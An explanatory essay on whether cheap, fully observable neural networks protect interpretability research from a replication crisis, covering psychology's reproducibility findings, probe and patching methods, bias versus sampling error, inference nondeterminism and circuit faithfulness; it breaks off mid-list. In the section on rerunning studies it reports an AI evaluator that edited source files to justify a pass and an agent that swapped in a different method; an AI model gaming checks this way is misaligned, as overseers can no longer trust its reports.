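# Do cheap, fully observable subjects protect interpretability research from a replication crisis?

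## The two views, and what a replication crisis is

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and produce intermediate values called activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all of these numbers, change any of them and run the network again. Interpretability researchers try to use the numbers to explain, in terms a person can follow, what parts of the network do, such as detecting curves or supplying the name of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

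A replication crisis is the discovery that many published findings in a field do not recur when researchers repeat the studies on new data. Psychology had one in the 2010s. One view is that interpretability has little reason to fear a similar crisis because its subjects are cheap and fully observable, while psychologists study people, who are expensive, variable and impossible to return to an earlier state. The other view is that the main danger to interpretability is a result that comes out the same every time but that researchers misinterpret. If so, much of what psychology did about its crisis would help interpretability very little.

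### How researchers look inside a network

Most of the findings at issue come from a handful of methods. One is the probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might feed the network a few thousand film reviews, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier to predict from them whether each review was favourable. High accuracy on reviews not used in training shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

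Activation patching tests directly whether the network uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, copies a single activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Ablation is a cruder method that sets the activation to zero or to its average and records what the network then gets wrong.

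After enough such interventions, a researcher can propose that a subset of the network's components, called a circuit, carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour survives.

Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activations using a few active "features" from a large set, and to reconstruct the original activations from those features. Someone then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it, perhaps "legal language". The name is that person's interpretation of the examples, and the training does not reward names that fit.

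All of these methods end by turning a number or a list into a claim about the network, and the disagreement is mostly about this last step.

### Psychology's repeat of a hundred studies

The standard measurement of psychology's replication problem is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), for which the 270 contributors to the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. To give the originals a fair chance, they used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review each design, registered the protocol publicly, and chose samples large enough to detect a real effect of the reported size 92 per cent of the time, on average.

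Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a positive result, nearly all of them at the conventional threshold of statistical significance (a result so large that chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty). If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have met that threshold too, but only 35 (36 per cent) did. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.403 in the originals to 0.197 in the repeats.

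The best-known figure, 36 per cent, is the lowest of the success rates in the Collaboration's summary. The replicating teams judged that 39 per cent of the effects had replicated. In 47 per cent of cases, the original effect lay within the margin of error of the repeat. When the Collaboration pooled each original with its repeat, 68 per cent of the pooled effects were significant, though this assumes that the originals were unbiased. Science News reported, in *Psychology's replication crisis sparks new debate*, that some researchers argued the project may have greatly underestimated how much of psychology replicates.

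Half of the effects from cognitive psychology (21 of 42) replicated by the significance test, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology (14 of 55). Of the 32 original results so strong that chance alone would produce them less than one time in a thousand, 20 replicated, but hardly any of the barely significant ones did. The teams' expertise made little difference.

Small samples and a preference for positive results are enough to produce most of this. Sampling error is the part of a result that depends on which cases happened to be drawn, and it is larger in small studies. If journals print mainly the studies that reach statistical significance, they print mainly those whose estimates were too high by chance, and repeats tend to find smaller effects. *Conceptual Strategies for Reproducibility of Precision Oncology Data and Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Steven Goodman,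 a Stanford epidemiologist who studies research methods, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Goodman supposes a true effect exactly one standard error in size (the standard error is the typical amount by which sampling error throws a study off) and "publishes" it only when the first study of a pair is significant. The effects shrink on repetition even though nobody has cheated and every study measured the same true effect. One can check this by hand. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so the published studies average about 2.5, two and a half times the true effect, while repeats of the same size average 1 and reach significance about one time in six.

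Real researchers also have what methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the choices of data, method and measure that they can vary until a result looks good. Varying them adds false positives to the inflated true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* counts such practices among the components of the crisis, along with publication bias and incomplete reporting of methods and data. Goodman has come to dislike the word "crisis". In an article from Stanford University (2026), he argues that it suggested studies are simply right or wrong, and so delayed scientists' recognition that the processes behind their results are noisier than they had thought.

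### Repeating a result and being right about it

People quote the Collaboration's numbers more often than the warning that came with them. A successful replication shows that a result is reliable, but any rival explanation that accounts for the original finding also accounts for the replication, so the replication does not favour the theory that the finding was meant to support. By its own count, the Collaboration had established none of the effects as either true or false.

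In *What does research reproducibility mean?*, Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) also worried that people use the vocabulary of reproducibility as a surrogate for "truth". They distinguished three kinds of reproducibility. A study has methods reproducibility if its description is complete enough for someone else to repeat the procedures exactly, on the same data. It has results reproducibility if a new study that follows the original procedures as closely as possible gets the same result. It has inferential reproducibility if people who reanalyse or repeat it come to the same conclusion.

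In interpretability, the first corresponds to an exact rerun, with the same code, model and inputs. This takes almost no effort, but the results may not match. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* points out that identical code can give different results in a different software environment. An exact rerun is also a weak test, and *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* objects to the common habit in computer science of treating re-computation as the whole of reproducibility.

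In interpretability, the counterpart of results reproducibility is replication on new data, which can be of two sorts where a psychologist would usually think of one. A researcher can feed new inputs to the same network, or train a new network from another seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and see whether the finding recurs. A result can easily hold up on new inputs but fail to recur in a newly trained network.

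Inferential reproducibility, as defined on Goodman's slide, concerns whether different people interpret the results in the same way. They may all do so and all be mistaken. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy, everyone in the household can weigh a suitcase, repeat the weighing the next day and agree on the wrong answer. *The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory* gives a proof of the general claim that true results are not perfectly reproducible and perfectly reproducible results are not always true.

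The same slides describe a case that should worry anyone who trains probes. Ovacheck was a test for ovarian cancer in which a computer program used patterns in laboratory measurements to tell patients from healthy people. It won wide acclaim and commercial licences. Keith Baggerly, a biostatistician who went through the data, remarked in 2004, "We can achieve perfect classification with noise". He was concerned that measurements drift with the instrument, the laboratory and the day, so a program can separate two groups of samples by how technicians handled them rather than by disease. Such a separation exists in the data, so an exact rerun will find it every time. Taking it as a sign of cancer is an interpretive error, which means treating a correct measurement as evidence for a claim it does not support.

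### The case for reassurance

The premises of the reassuring view appear in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021), which lists the ways in which Olah's work on artificial networks is easier than a neuroscientist's work on brains. Most of these advantages relate to some cause of psychology's replication problems.

Recordings of a model's neurons contain no noise. An experimenter can record the same neurons again, and they will not have changed or tired. When a psychologist tests a person twice, the first test can affect the result of the second.

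Interpretability researchers have a nearly unlimited supply of stimuli. According to Olah, it is not unusual to record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of natural stimuli. The studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated had a median of 54 degrees of freedom, which for most designs means roughly 54 participants. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 54 cases to a million makes it about 136 times smaller. Researchers with a borderline result can therefore test more stimuli and resolve it within an afternoon.

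Interpretability researchers can all study the same network. Olah and his colleagues know that a particular unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is a car detector, and researchers elsewhere can examine that same unit. When a replication fails in psychology, the original researchers can always say that the new participants or setting differed in an important way, and sometimes they are right. Two laboratories with the same file of weights can't explain a failed replication that way.

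Network researchers also have a complete record of their subject, including the strength of every connection. Neuroscientists would be glad to have a full map of which neurons connect to which, and even that map would leave out the strengths. In image networks, many neurons are shifted copies of one another with identical weights, so there are far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah estimates that the early visual part of InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can study a thousand neurons one by one and check an explanation of what a neuron does against its incoming weights.

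Researchers can also intervene easily by silencing a neuron, forcing it to a chosen value, or editing single connections. Olah mentions a team that rewrote a large piece of a network by hand and spliced it back in. Researchers don't have to infer cause from correlation, because the experiment that would separate them takes a few lines of code.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He adds that biologists are not discouraged, even though their systems are harder to understand.

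Olah is explaining why one might hope to understand networks faster than brains, and Potts is replying to people who think the project hopeless. Neither infers that irreproducible findings are a minor worry. An argument for that conclusion, reconstructed here, would run roughly as follows. Effects in psychology shrank when studies were repeated because samples were small, measurements were noisy and subjects differed between laboratories. Interpretability researchers can avoid all three problems. Inflated findings should therefore be rare in their field, and the few that do occur should not last, since any reader with the code can test them on new inputs.

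Much of this is right, but quick experiments also make false positives easier to produce. A researcher who can test a hypothesis in a minute can test twenty versions of it in twenty minutes. If there is no real effect and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the usual 0.05 threshold is 64 per cent. Testing the winning version once more on new inputs is a quick remedy. Full access makes that check easy, but someone still has to decide to run it.

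Olah's own essay describes the other difficulty. In his experience, one of the hardest problems is saying what a neuron detects. It may respond to dog heads, to an ear, to fur that parts in a certain way, or to something unrelated that tends to appear in the same photographs. He adds that researchers do not know the range of functions a neuron might plausibly perform, so they cannot list two or three hypotheses and design an experiment to choose among them. His preferred tool is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until the neuron responds strongly, so whatever appears in the picture is there because it raised the response. This helps, though he cautions about the constraints that researchers place on the pictures. But the problem is one of interpretation, and a million more photographs of dogs would do little to solve it.

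### The case for worry

The opposing view accepts all five premises, and one of its clearest statements comes from Olah himself. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn describe a pattern they see in some interpretability papers. The researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure the metric with great rigour, including line plots and error bars. The weak point is the claim that the metric tracks the property at all, which the error bars do not test. Olah and Jermyn call this "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's name for work that has the outward form of research but lacks the substance.

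Their example comes from their own team, which tried tanh-regularization in dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, but when people later examined the features themselves, the team realised that the statistics had misled them. Computing the same statistics on a hundred times as much text would have given them tighter error bars around the same misleading numbers.

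Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is more prone to a replication crisis than an established science because mature fields work with a short list of hypotheses. A physicist can design an experiment to decide between general relativity and a named competitor, and a single well-chosen measurement may be enough. A nineteenth-century physicist who wondered what powers the Sun could not test the right answer, nuclear physics, because nobody had thought of it. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are still in that position, with even the question of whether "features" are the right unit of description still open.

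So they recommend observing directly, and treating statistics with suspicion until somebody has done so. They trust an observation when it shows what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so intricate that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope show such a pattern, and they would still count as evidence if he had looked at a hundred uninteresting things first. They grant that it is very easy to fool oneself this way. For example, certain saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a network, look highly structured mainly because the original image was.

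*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related diagnosis but recommends nearly the opposite remedy, more formal statistics. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the day. The analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested many locations without correcting for their number. Several interpretability methods similarly return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and correcting for multiple tests fixes only the easy cases. The paper sorts what can go wrong into four failure modes, and a single study can suffer from all of them. Suppose a researcher claims, based on a probe and a circuit, that a language model works out the sentiment of film reviews in its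 eighth layer.

Estimation error is the familiar problem, and standard statistical practice deals with it. For example, a probe might score 74 per cent on one batch of reviews and 66 per cent on another, a circuit might change with the random seed, or a researcher might try every layer and report only the best result.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, if the network represents sentiment in a form that no linear classifier can detect, the best linear probe will predict it poorly.

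Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well, so the evidence can't single out one of them. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, which are both active on every favourable review, and either is enough to make the network answer "favourable". If we ablate everything except A, the network still answers correctly, so A passes the usual test for a circuit. B passes the same test. Ablating A alone changes nothing, which could mislead someone into concluding that A contributes nothing. All of these measurements are exact, and repeating them on a million more reviews of the same sort would give the same results. A different experiment, such as ablating both components at once, would help.

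The remaining failure is a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. The probe shows that researchers can decode sentiment from the eighth layer, which doesn't establish the claim that the network works out sentiment there. An explicit control catches many of these mismatches. In a random-network control, for example, the researcher runs the same analysis on a network whose weights are wholly or partly random, to see what result it gives where nothing was learned.

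*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives these distinctions a formal shape. Let μ be the distribution of questions that an explanation ought to answer about a network ("what would the output be if this activation were zero?"), let q be one such question, and let D measure the gap between the network's true answer and the answer that the explanation e gives. The risk of the explanation is its average gap:

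$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q\big)\right]$$

If the lowest achievable risk is still high, the permitted class of explanations is misspecified. If more than one explanation achieves the lowest risk, and they differ in ways that matter, the task is not identifiable. Estimation error arises because researchers can average over only a finite number of questions and inputs. The formula does not capture the mismatch, which occurs when someone minimises the risk for one set of questions and then makes a claim about another.

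This complaint is consistent with the list of advantages. The same paper calls interpretability's position favourable compared with other sciences because the system is fully accessible, and researchers can intervene as they like and build any control network they need. The complaint is that access alone does not lead researchers to ask the question that would distinguish between the explanations.

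### The disagreement as a sum

For claims that come down to a single number, one can state the dispute quite exactly. Take a claim about networks in general, say that ablating a certain kind of component lowers a score by some average amount across all networks of a given type. A researcher measures the drop in M networks, on N prompts each, and averages. Every single measurement is then the true value plus three departures from it. The first is a bias b, the distance between what the method measures and what the claim is about, and it is the same each time. The second is the amount by which the particular network differs from the average network, with a typical size σ_m. The third is the scatter from prompt to prompt, with a typical size σ_p. If the researcher draws networks and prompts independently, the second and third tend to cancel as they accumulate, and the bias does not:

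$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{MN}$$

To compare the terms, let b = 0.05, σ_m = 0.10 and σ_p = 0.50. These values are invented but not outlandish, and they make prompts by far the noisiest source of error and the bias the smallest. The last column is the square root of the sum, which gives the typical error in the same units as the measurement.

| Networks (M) | Prompts per network (N) | Bias term | Network term | Prompt term | Typical error |
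|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.00000025 | 0.112 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.073 |
| 25 | 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 | 0.054 |

With one network, going from a hundred prompts to a million removes almost all of the prompt noise but only reduces the typical error from 0.122 to 0.112. Spreading the original hundred runs over 25 networks, with four prompts each, gives a much lower error than running a million prompts on one network. Running a million prompts on each of the 25 networks reduces the error to 0.054, and no sample of any size reduces it below 0.05.

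The reassuring view is right about the third term, which cheap inputs can reduce to almost nothing. It is less reassuring about the second, because training 25 networks costs far more than running 25 prompts, and hardly anyone could train 25 of the largest models. The premise that everyone can study the same network even weakens the case here. If everyone studies the same InceptionV1, the sample for a claim about networks in general is one network (M = 1), even if ten laboratories confirm one another's findings on it.

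But many claims in interpretability are about one particular network. For those, the σ_m term drops out, because the network's differences from other models are part of the answer rather than a source of error. That leaves b² + σ_p²/N. With the same values, the typical error is 0.071 at a hundred prompts and 0.050 at a million, where nearly all of it is bias. The reassuring view is strongest for claims of this kind, and a fair amount of practical work makes them. The σ_m term still applies when a paper studies one model and draws conclusions about "language models".

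The bias is also hardest to notice under these same conditions. With a million prompts on one network, the standard error is 0.0005, so the researcher reports a value with a margin of about plus or minus 0.001, but the value is off by fifty times that margin. A second laboratory using its own million prompts will typically get a result within 0.001 of the first, so the finding replicates despite the error. The table could show the bias only because its values were made up in advance. To detect the bias in practice, a researcher needs something beyond the measurements themselves, such as a control network in which the right answer is "nothing here", or a system whose workings somebody already knows.

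The formula understates interpretability's problems in one respect, because it assumes that there is a single true value to estimate. In the toy case of A and B, there is no such value until someone defines "the circuit", so the sum has no term for non-identifiability. The formula also doesn't show how large b tends to be in published work. Learning that requires cases in which researchers went back to a finding and found out what was wrong with it.

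## Rerunning published interpretability studies

Rechecking a published finding usually starts with running its code. The view that interpretability research is protected from a replication crisis assumes that the code will reproduce the same numbers, that running it takes few resources, and that someone will bother to run it. Peer review provides little evidence for these assumptions, because reviewers mostly read the paper and often lack the time to run the code.

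### Thirty projects run again

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to check 30 interpretability projects. Only ten were human research, including work on editing the facts in a language model and on a chess-playing network. An AI research agent wrote the other twenty for the evaluation. Ten of those tested a hypothesis from an established paper, such as how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, picks out the right name at the end of a sentence about two people, and the rest began with only an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

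The evaluator ran each project's code block by block. It then tried to reproduce the results from the plan and the code in a fresh session, without seeing the final report, and counted a result as matching if it came within 5 per cent. It also tried each finding on a new model or new inputs, with up to three attempts at choosing suitable ones. It marked each check on a checklist as a pass or a fail. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times, and a project passed a check only if it did so in all three runs.

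| Check | Share of the 30 projects that failed |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility check | over 90% |
| At least one coherence check (do plan, code and conclusions fit together?) | 80% |
| Main results come with a measure of uncertainty or significance | 80% |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 23.3% |
| Choices and conclusions have a stated justification | 23.3% |
| Effects are clearly larger than trivial | 6.7% |

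The top figure is the share of projects that failed at least one of up to eleven reproducibility checks, so it does not mean that nine findings in ten disappeared. A project with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing each of eleven checks would fail at least one 69 per cent of the time. Four of the checks concern the code itself, and projects failed these 60 per cent of the time on average. But two of those four test only for tidiness, by looking for blocks of code that repeat another block or serve no purpose. Many of the crashes came from missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the research agent often fixed them a few blocks later.

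Of the 30 projects, 24 (80 per cent) gave no proper measure of uncertainty for their main results. These were all 20 projects by the research agent and four of the ten by people. That share is so close to the coherence figure that hardly any project can have failed on coherence for another reason alone.

Some of the individual failures are more serious. One of the human projects, on removing a concept from a language model, reported probe results and tests against attacks, but its repository had no code for either. Another included a notebook file too damaged to open. Nobody can rerun code that is missing or unreadable, however little computing it needs. The research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit that retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, which means the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong answer. In another project, ablating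 the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

The most instructive case is a project on how GPT-2 completes acronyms. The research agent reported a score of 0.66 for the match between its circuit and the full model. The evaluator got a better score, 0.72, and found a discrepancy in all three runs. The research agent had computed its score on only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the evaluator had followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The gap may well be due to chance. If the score is an ordinary correlation across 20 examples, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. The better score casts doubt on the original evaluation, because a reader of the report would have thought that 0.66 was based on all the data. The human expert who checked the project missed this, and anyone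 who only reran the original code would have missed it too, because the code would have used the same 20 examples and printed 0.66.

To check the AI evaluator, three of the human authors reviewed the projects using the same checklists, one expert to each project. They agreed with the evaluator on more than 80 per cent of the verdicts. They found 87 failures, of which the evaluator caught 67, and it reported another 51 they had not noted. When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average, and the evaluator failed far too many projects. This is decent evidence that running the code matters, though the human judges had built the system. Bai and colleagues also report that the evaluator tended to avoid giving bad marks. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, until they restricted its access.

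As for cost, the experts needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human project, and the evaluator about one.

### Sixteen claims without their papers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, set a harder task. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that proposes and tests hypotheses about neural networks. The researchers chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave the system only the claim from each, with no access to the paper or its code, so it had to design its own experiment. This is closer to what a sceptical colleague would do, and unreported choices in the original code can't carry over into the new one.

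Three human experts then scored how well Mechanist had carried out the experiments. It averaged 87.2 per cent for its use of data, 83.3 for experimental design, 92.2 for execution and 86.5 for the analysis of results. The experts considered, for instance, whether it kept training and test data apart and whether it intervened on the network before making a causal claim. If its result differed from the original paper's, it could still score well by explaining the discrepancy plausibly. The scores therefore do not show how many of the 16 claims held up, and they cannot be compared with psychology's 36 per cent replication rate.

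A failed replication by an AI agent needs a second look, because the agent itself may have caused the failure. Wang and colleagues gave the same claims to Claude Code and to an older, weaker system called AI Scientist. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and misplaced files, and ended with only a minimal experiment. In one experiment, Claude Code replaced the required method with a different one.

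A successful replication can mislead too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent explain the components of six published circuits and compared its explanations with those of the human researchers. The agent did rather well, but its language model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that already knows the expected answer provides little independent support for it, even if it runs all the experiments. Even when researchers withhold the paper, as Wang and colleagues did, the model may have read it in training, although this is less likely for recent papers.

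### Why the same prompt can get different answers

The problems so far have been incomplete code and unreported choices. The computation itself may also be a problem, at least for language models.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt often gets different answers on different runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why, starting with how computers add numbers.

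Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such sums.

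Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of cores in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models does not make results vary at random, contrary to a common explanation. A GPU has many cores working at once, and results would vary if the order of addition depended on which core finished first. But when a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times, it gave exactly the same result each time, and the operations that a language model uses to produce an answer behave in the same way.

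A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, whose size varies with how busy the server is. The person sending the prompt can neither see nor control this. When the batch is large, each core has enough work to do whole sums by itself. Many cores would be idle if the software handled a small batch this way, so it splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the order of addition and hence the last digits of the result.

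Most of these differences are too small to affect anything. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digits can change which one scores higher. That token then becomes part of the model's input, so the two answers may have little in common from there on.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model was about to give Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

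The fix is to rewrite the operations that contain long sums so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 items into four equal parts because four cores are free. The rewritten software always splits it into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

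The fix also makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a batch that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The fix can slow other users' requests too. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the server's output dropped by 56 per cent when a single request in a batch needed a repeatable answer. Companies that serve millions of people therefore have a good reason to leave the fix switched off.

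Batch size is one of several causes. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment on a server that reuses stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. This reuse also changes how the software divides up the sums. Every request in the experiment was sent alone so that the batch could not vary. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by as much as 16.6 points when researchers changed only the software running the model.

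This is usually a minor problem for interpretability work. Researchers who have the weights normally run the network on their own machine, with a batch size they chose, and get the same numbers each time. A second laboratory with a different GPU or software version may get slightly different activations, but the differences will rarely matter to an ablation effect averaged over a thousand prompts. I expect more trouble in studies that classify generated text or depend on which of two nearly equal components ranks first. Two runs can also produce the same text through different computations, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities of individual tokens as well as the finished answers.

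### Who has the weights

Researchers can count on full access only to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these models, record every activation and keep a copy indefinitely. GPT-2 is still a standard subject seven years after its release.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Outsiders can send prompts and read the answers, but only the developer's staff and people they give access can look at activations or ablate parts of the model. Once the developer withdraws the model, no one outside the company can repeat any experiment on it, even one that needs only prompts.

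In Wang and colleagues' own work, Mechanist tested whether models confuse facts with what another person believes, and found this confusion in the closed models GPT, Gemini and Claude as well as in several open models. But it looked for the components responsible in Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers have published weights from many stages of training. Similarly, the six circuits that Haklay and colleagues re-examined all come from GPT-2, Pythia and an early Llama model.

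If a developer publishes a finding about the inside of its closed model, outsiders can look for the same thing in an open model. Finding it there would suggest that the finding is general, but failing to find it would be weak evidence against the original claim, because the two networks may differ. Sharing the weights is meant to rule out that explanation by letting outsiders study the same network.

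### What an exact rerun cannot detect

Suppose now that everything works. The code is complete, the weights are public, and a rerun gives the same numbers to the last digit.

A researcher wants to know which attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) help a model recognise sarcasm. They ablate 200 heads one at a time, and test each time whether the model does worse on a set of sentences. In truth none of the 200 has any effect on average. If the tests are independent and the threshold is 5 per cent, about ten heads will pass anyway:

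$$200 \times 0.05 = 10$$

A colleague who reruns the code on the same sentences will find the same ten heads, with the same effects and the same significance levels. The accident that produced them lies in the choice of sentences, and the rerun uses those sentences again. With fresh sentences, each of the ten has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a second time:

$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

On average half a head is left, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten survives.

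Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests corrects for this without new data. With 200 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00025, and the chance of any false positive is about 5 per cent. But readers can apply this correction only if they know that there were 200 tests. If the paper describes ten heads and the released code tests only those ten, a rerun will reproduce all ten results but won't reveal the other 190 tests.

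Results are also inflated when a researcher tries many versions of one analysis and reports the best. If there is no real effect, the best of 20 independent versions will be about 1.9 standard errors above zero on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. On a small network, running a thousand versions may take one night. Reporting only the best need not be dishonest, because the researcher may think of the earlier versions as attempts to get the code to work.

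In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking among the field's common pitfalls and note that just switching output measures can change which components look important. They advise researchers to test on random or complete slices of the data and to report the cases that failed. Someone who reruns a study's published code can't tell whether the researcher followed this advice.

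### How often anyone checks

Defenders of the reassuring view can reply that a critic can test the winning version on fresh data just as easily. Haklay and colleagues did this for one of their six circuits. Earlier researchers had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that at each word it attends to the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples from a large public collection of text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. If the 150 cases are independent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure is most likely below half.

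The original label has some basis, since a head that attended to earlier words at random would pick the previous one far less often. The label may also fit better on the narrow set of sentences for which the earlier researchers proposed it. But a reader who takes it literally will be wrong more than half the time about what the head does. Finding this out took 150 examples, which is good evidence that critics can work quickly.

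It is much harder to show that they usually do. According to Lan and colleagues, many replications, criticisms and negative results never become papers because they are too small or not new enough. They end up in forum posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them and some will be deleted. Lan and colleagues think that leading groups check their own work rigorously, but that the wider field has no such assurance and no standard way to audit a study.

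This also makes the rate of replication almost impossible to estimate. If a finding has no published replication, perhaps nobody has tried it on new data, or perhaps several people have tried, failed, and told only their colleagues. A newcomer choosing what to build on can't tell which, and may spend a month rediscovering that the finding doesn't replicate.

Researchers rerun famous results to learn the methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings so that readers can try the methods themselves. This practice would probably expose a well-known result that didn't run at all, but it does much less to check ordinary papers that nobody teaches.

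Lan and colleagues name one organised effort, Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. They would also like a public platform where people can attach replications and criticisms to a paper at any time after publication. This would preserve the checks that people already make, but someone would still have to do the rest. Checking a repository takes three or four hours, so the obstacle is less the cost of computing than how little people gain from checking someone else's result.

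## Circuits and features that change with the analysis or the seed

A published circuit or feature comes from one set of prompts, one way of ablating components and one run of the analysis. Researchers test how much the finding depends on these choices by varying the analysis while keeping the network fixed. They usually do this with a circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The circuit that supplies a name

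Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small nearly always scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model does this. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name higher 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points.

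A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and answering with the one that is left. The team looked for attention heads that carry out these steps, using a form of activation patching that they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output on the first sentence with its output on the second, but only along the direct route from that head to the part of the network they were studying. If Mary's lead shrank, the head had been supplying something the answer relied on. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

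The team identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. "Duplicate token heads" detect that John has already appeared, "S-inhibition heads" steer later heads away from his name, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads push against the right answer, and they could only guess why.

To test the circuit, they ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Mary's average lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the lead. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

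The team was surprised that knocking out all the name mover heads at once reduced the lead by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the team added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit.

### Where the 87 per cent comes from

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, went back to this circuit and changed the way of testing it. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

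- how finely to divide the network into components;
- whether to ablate a whole component or a single connection between two components;
- what value to put in place of the original activation;
- whether to ablate at every word or only at particular words;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a spoiled one;
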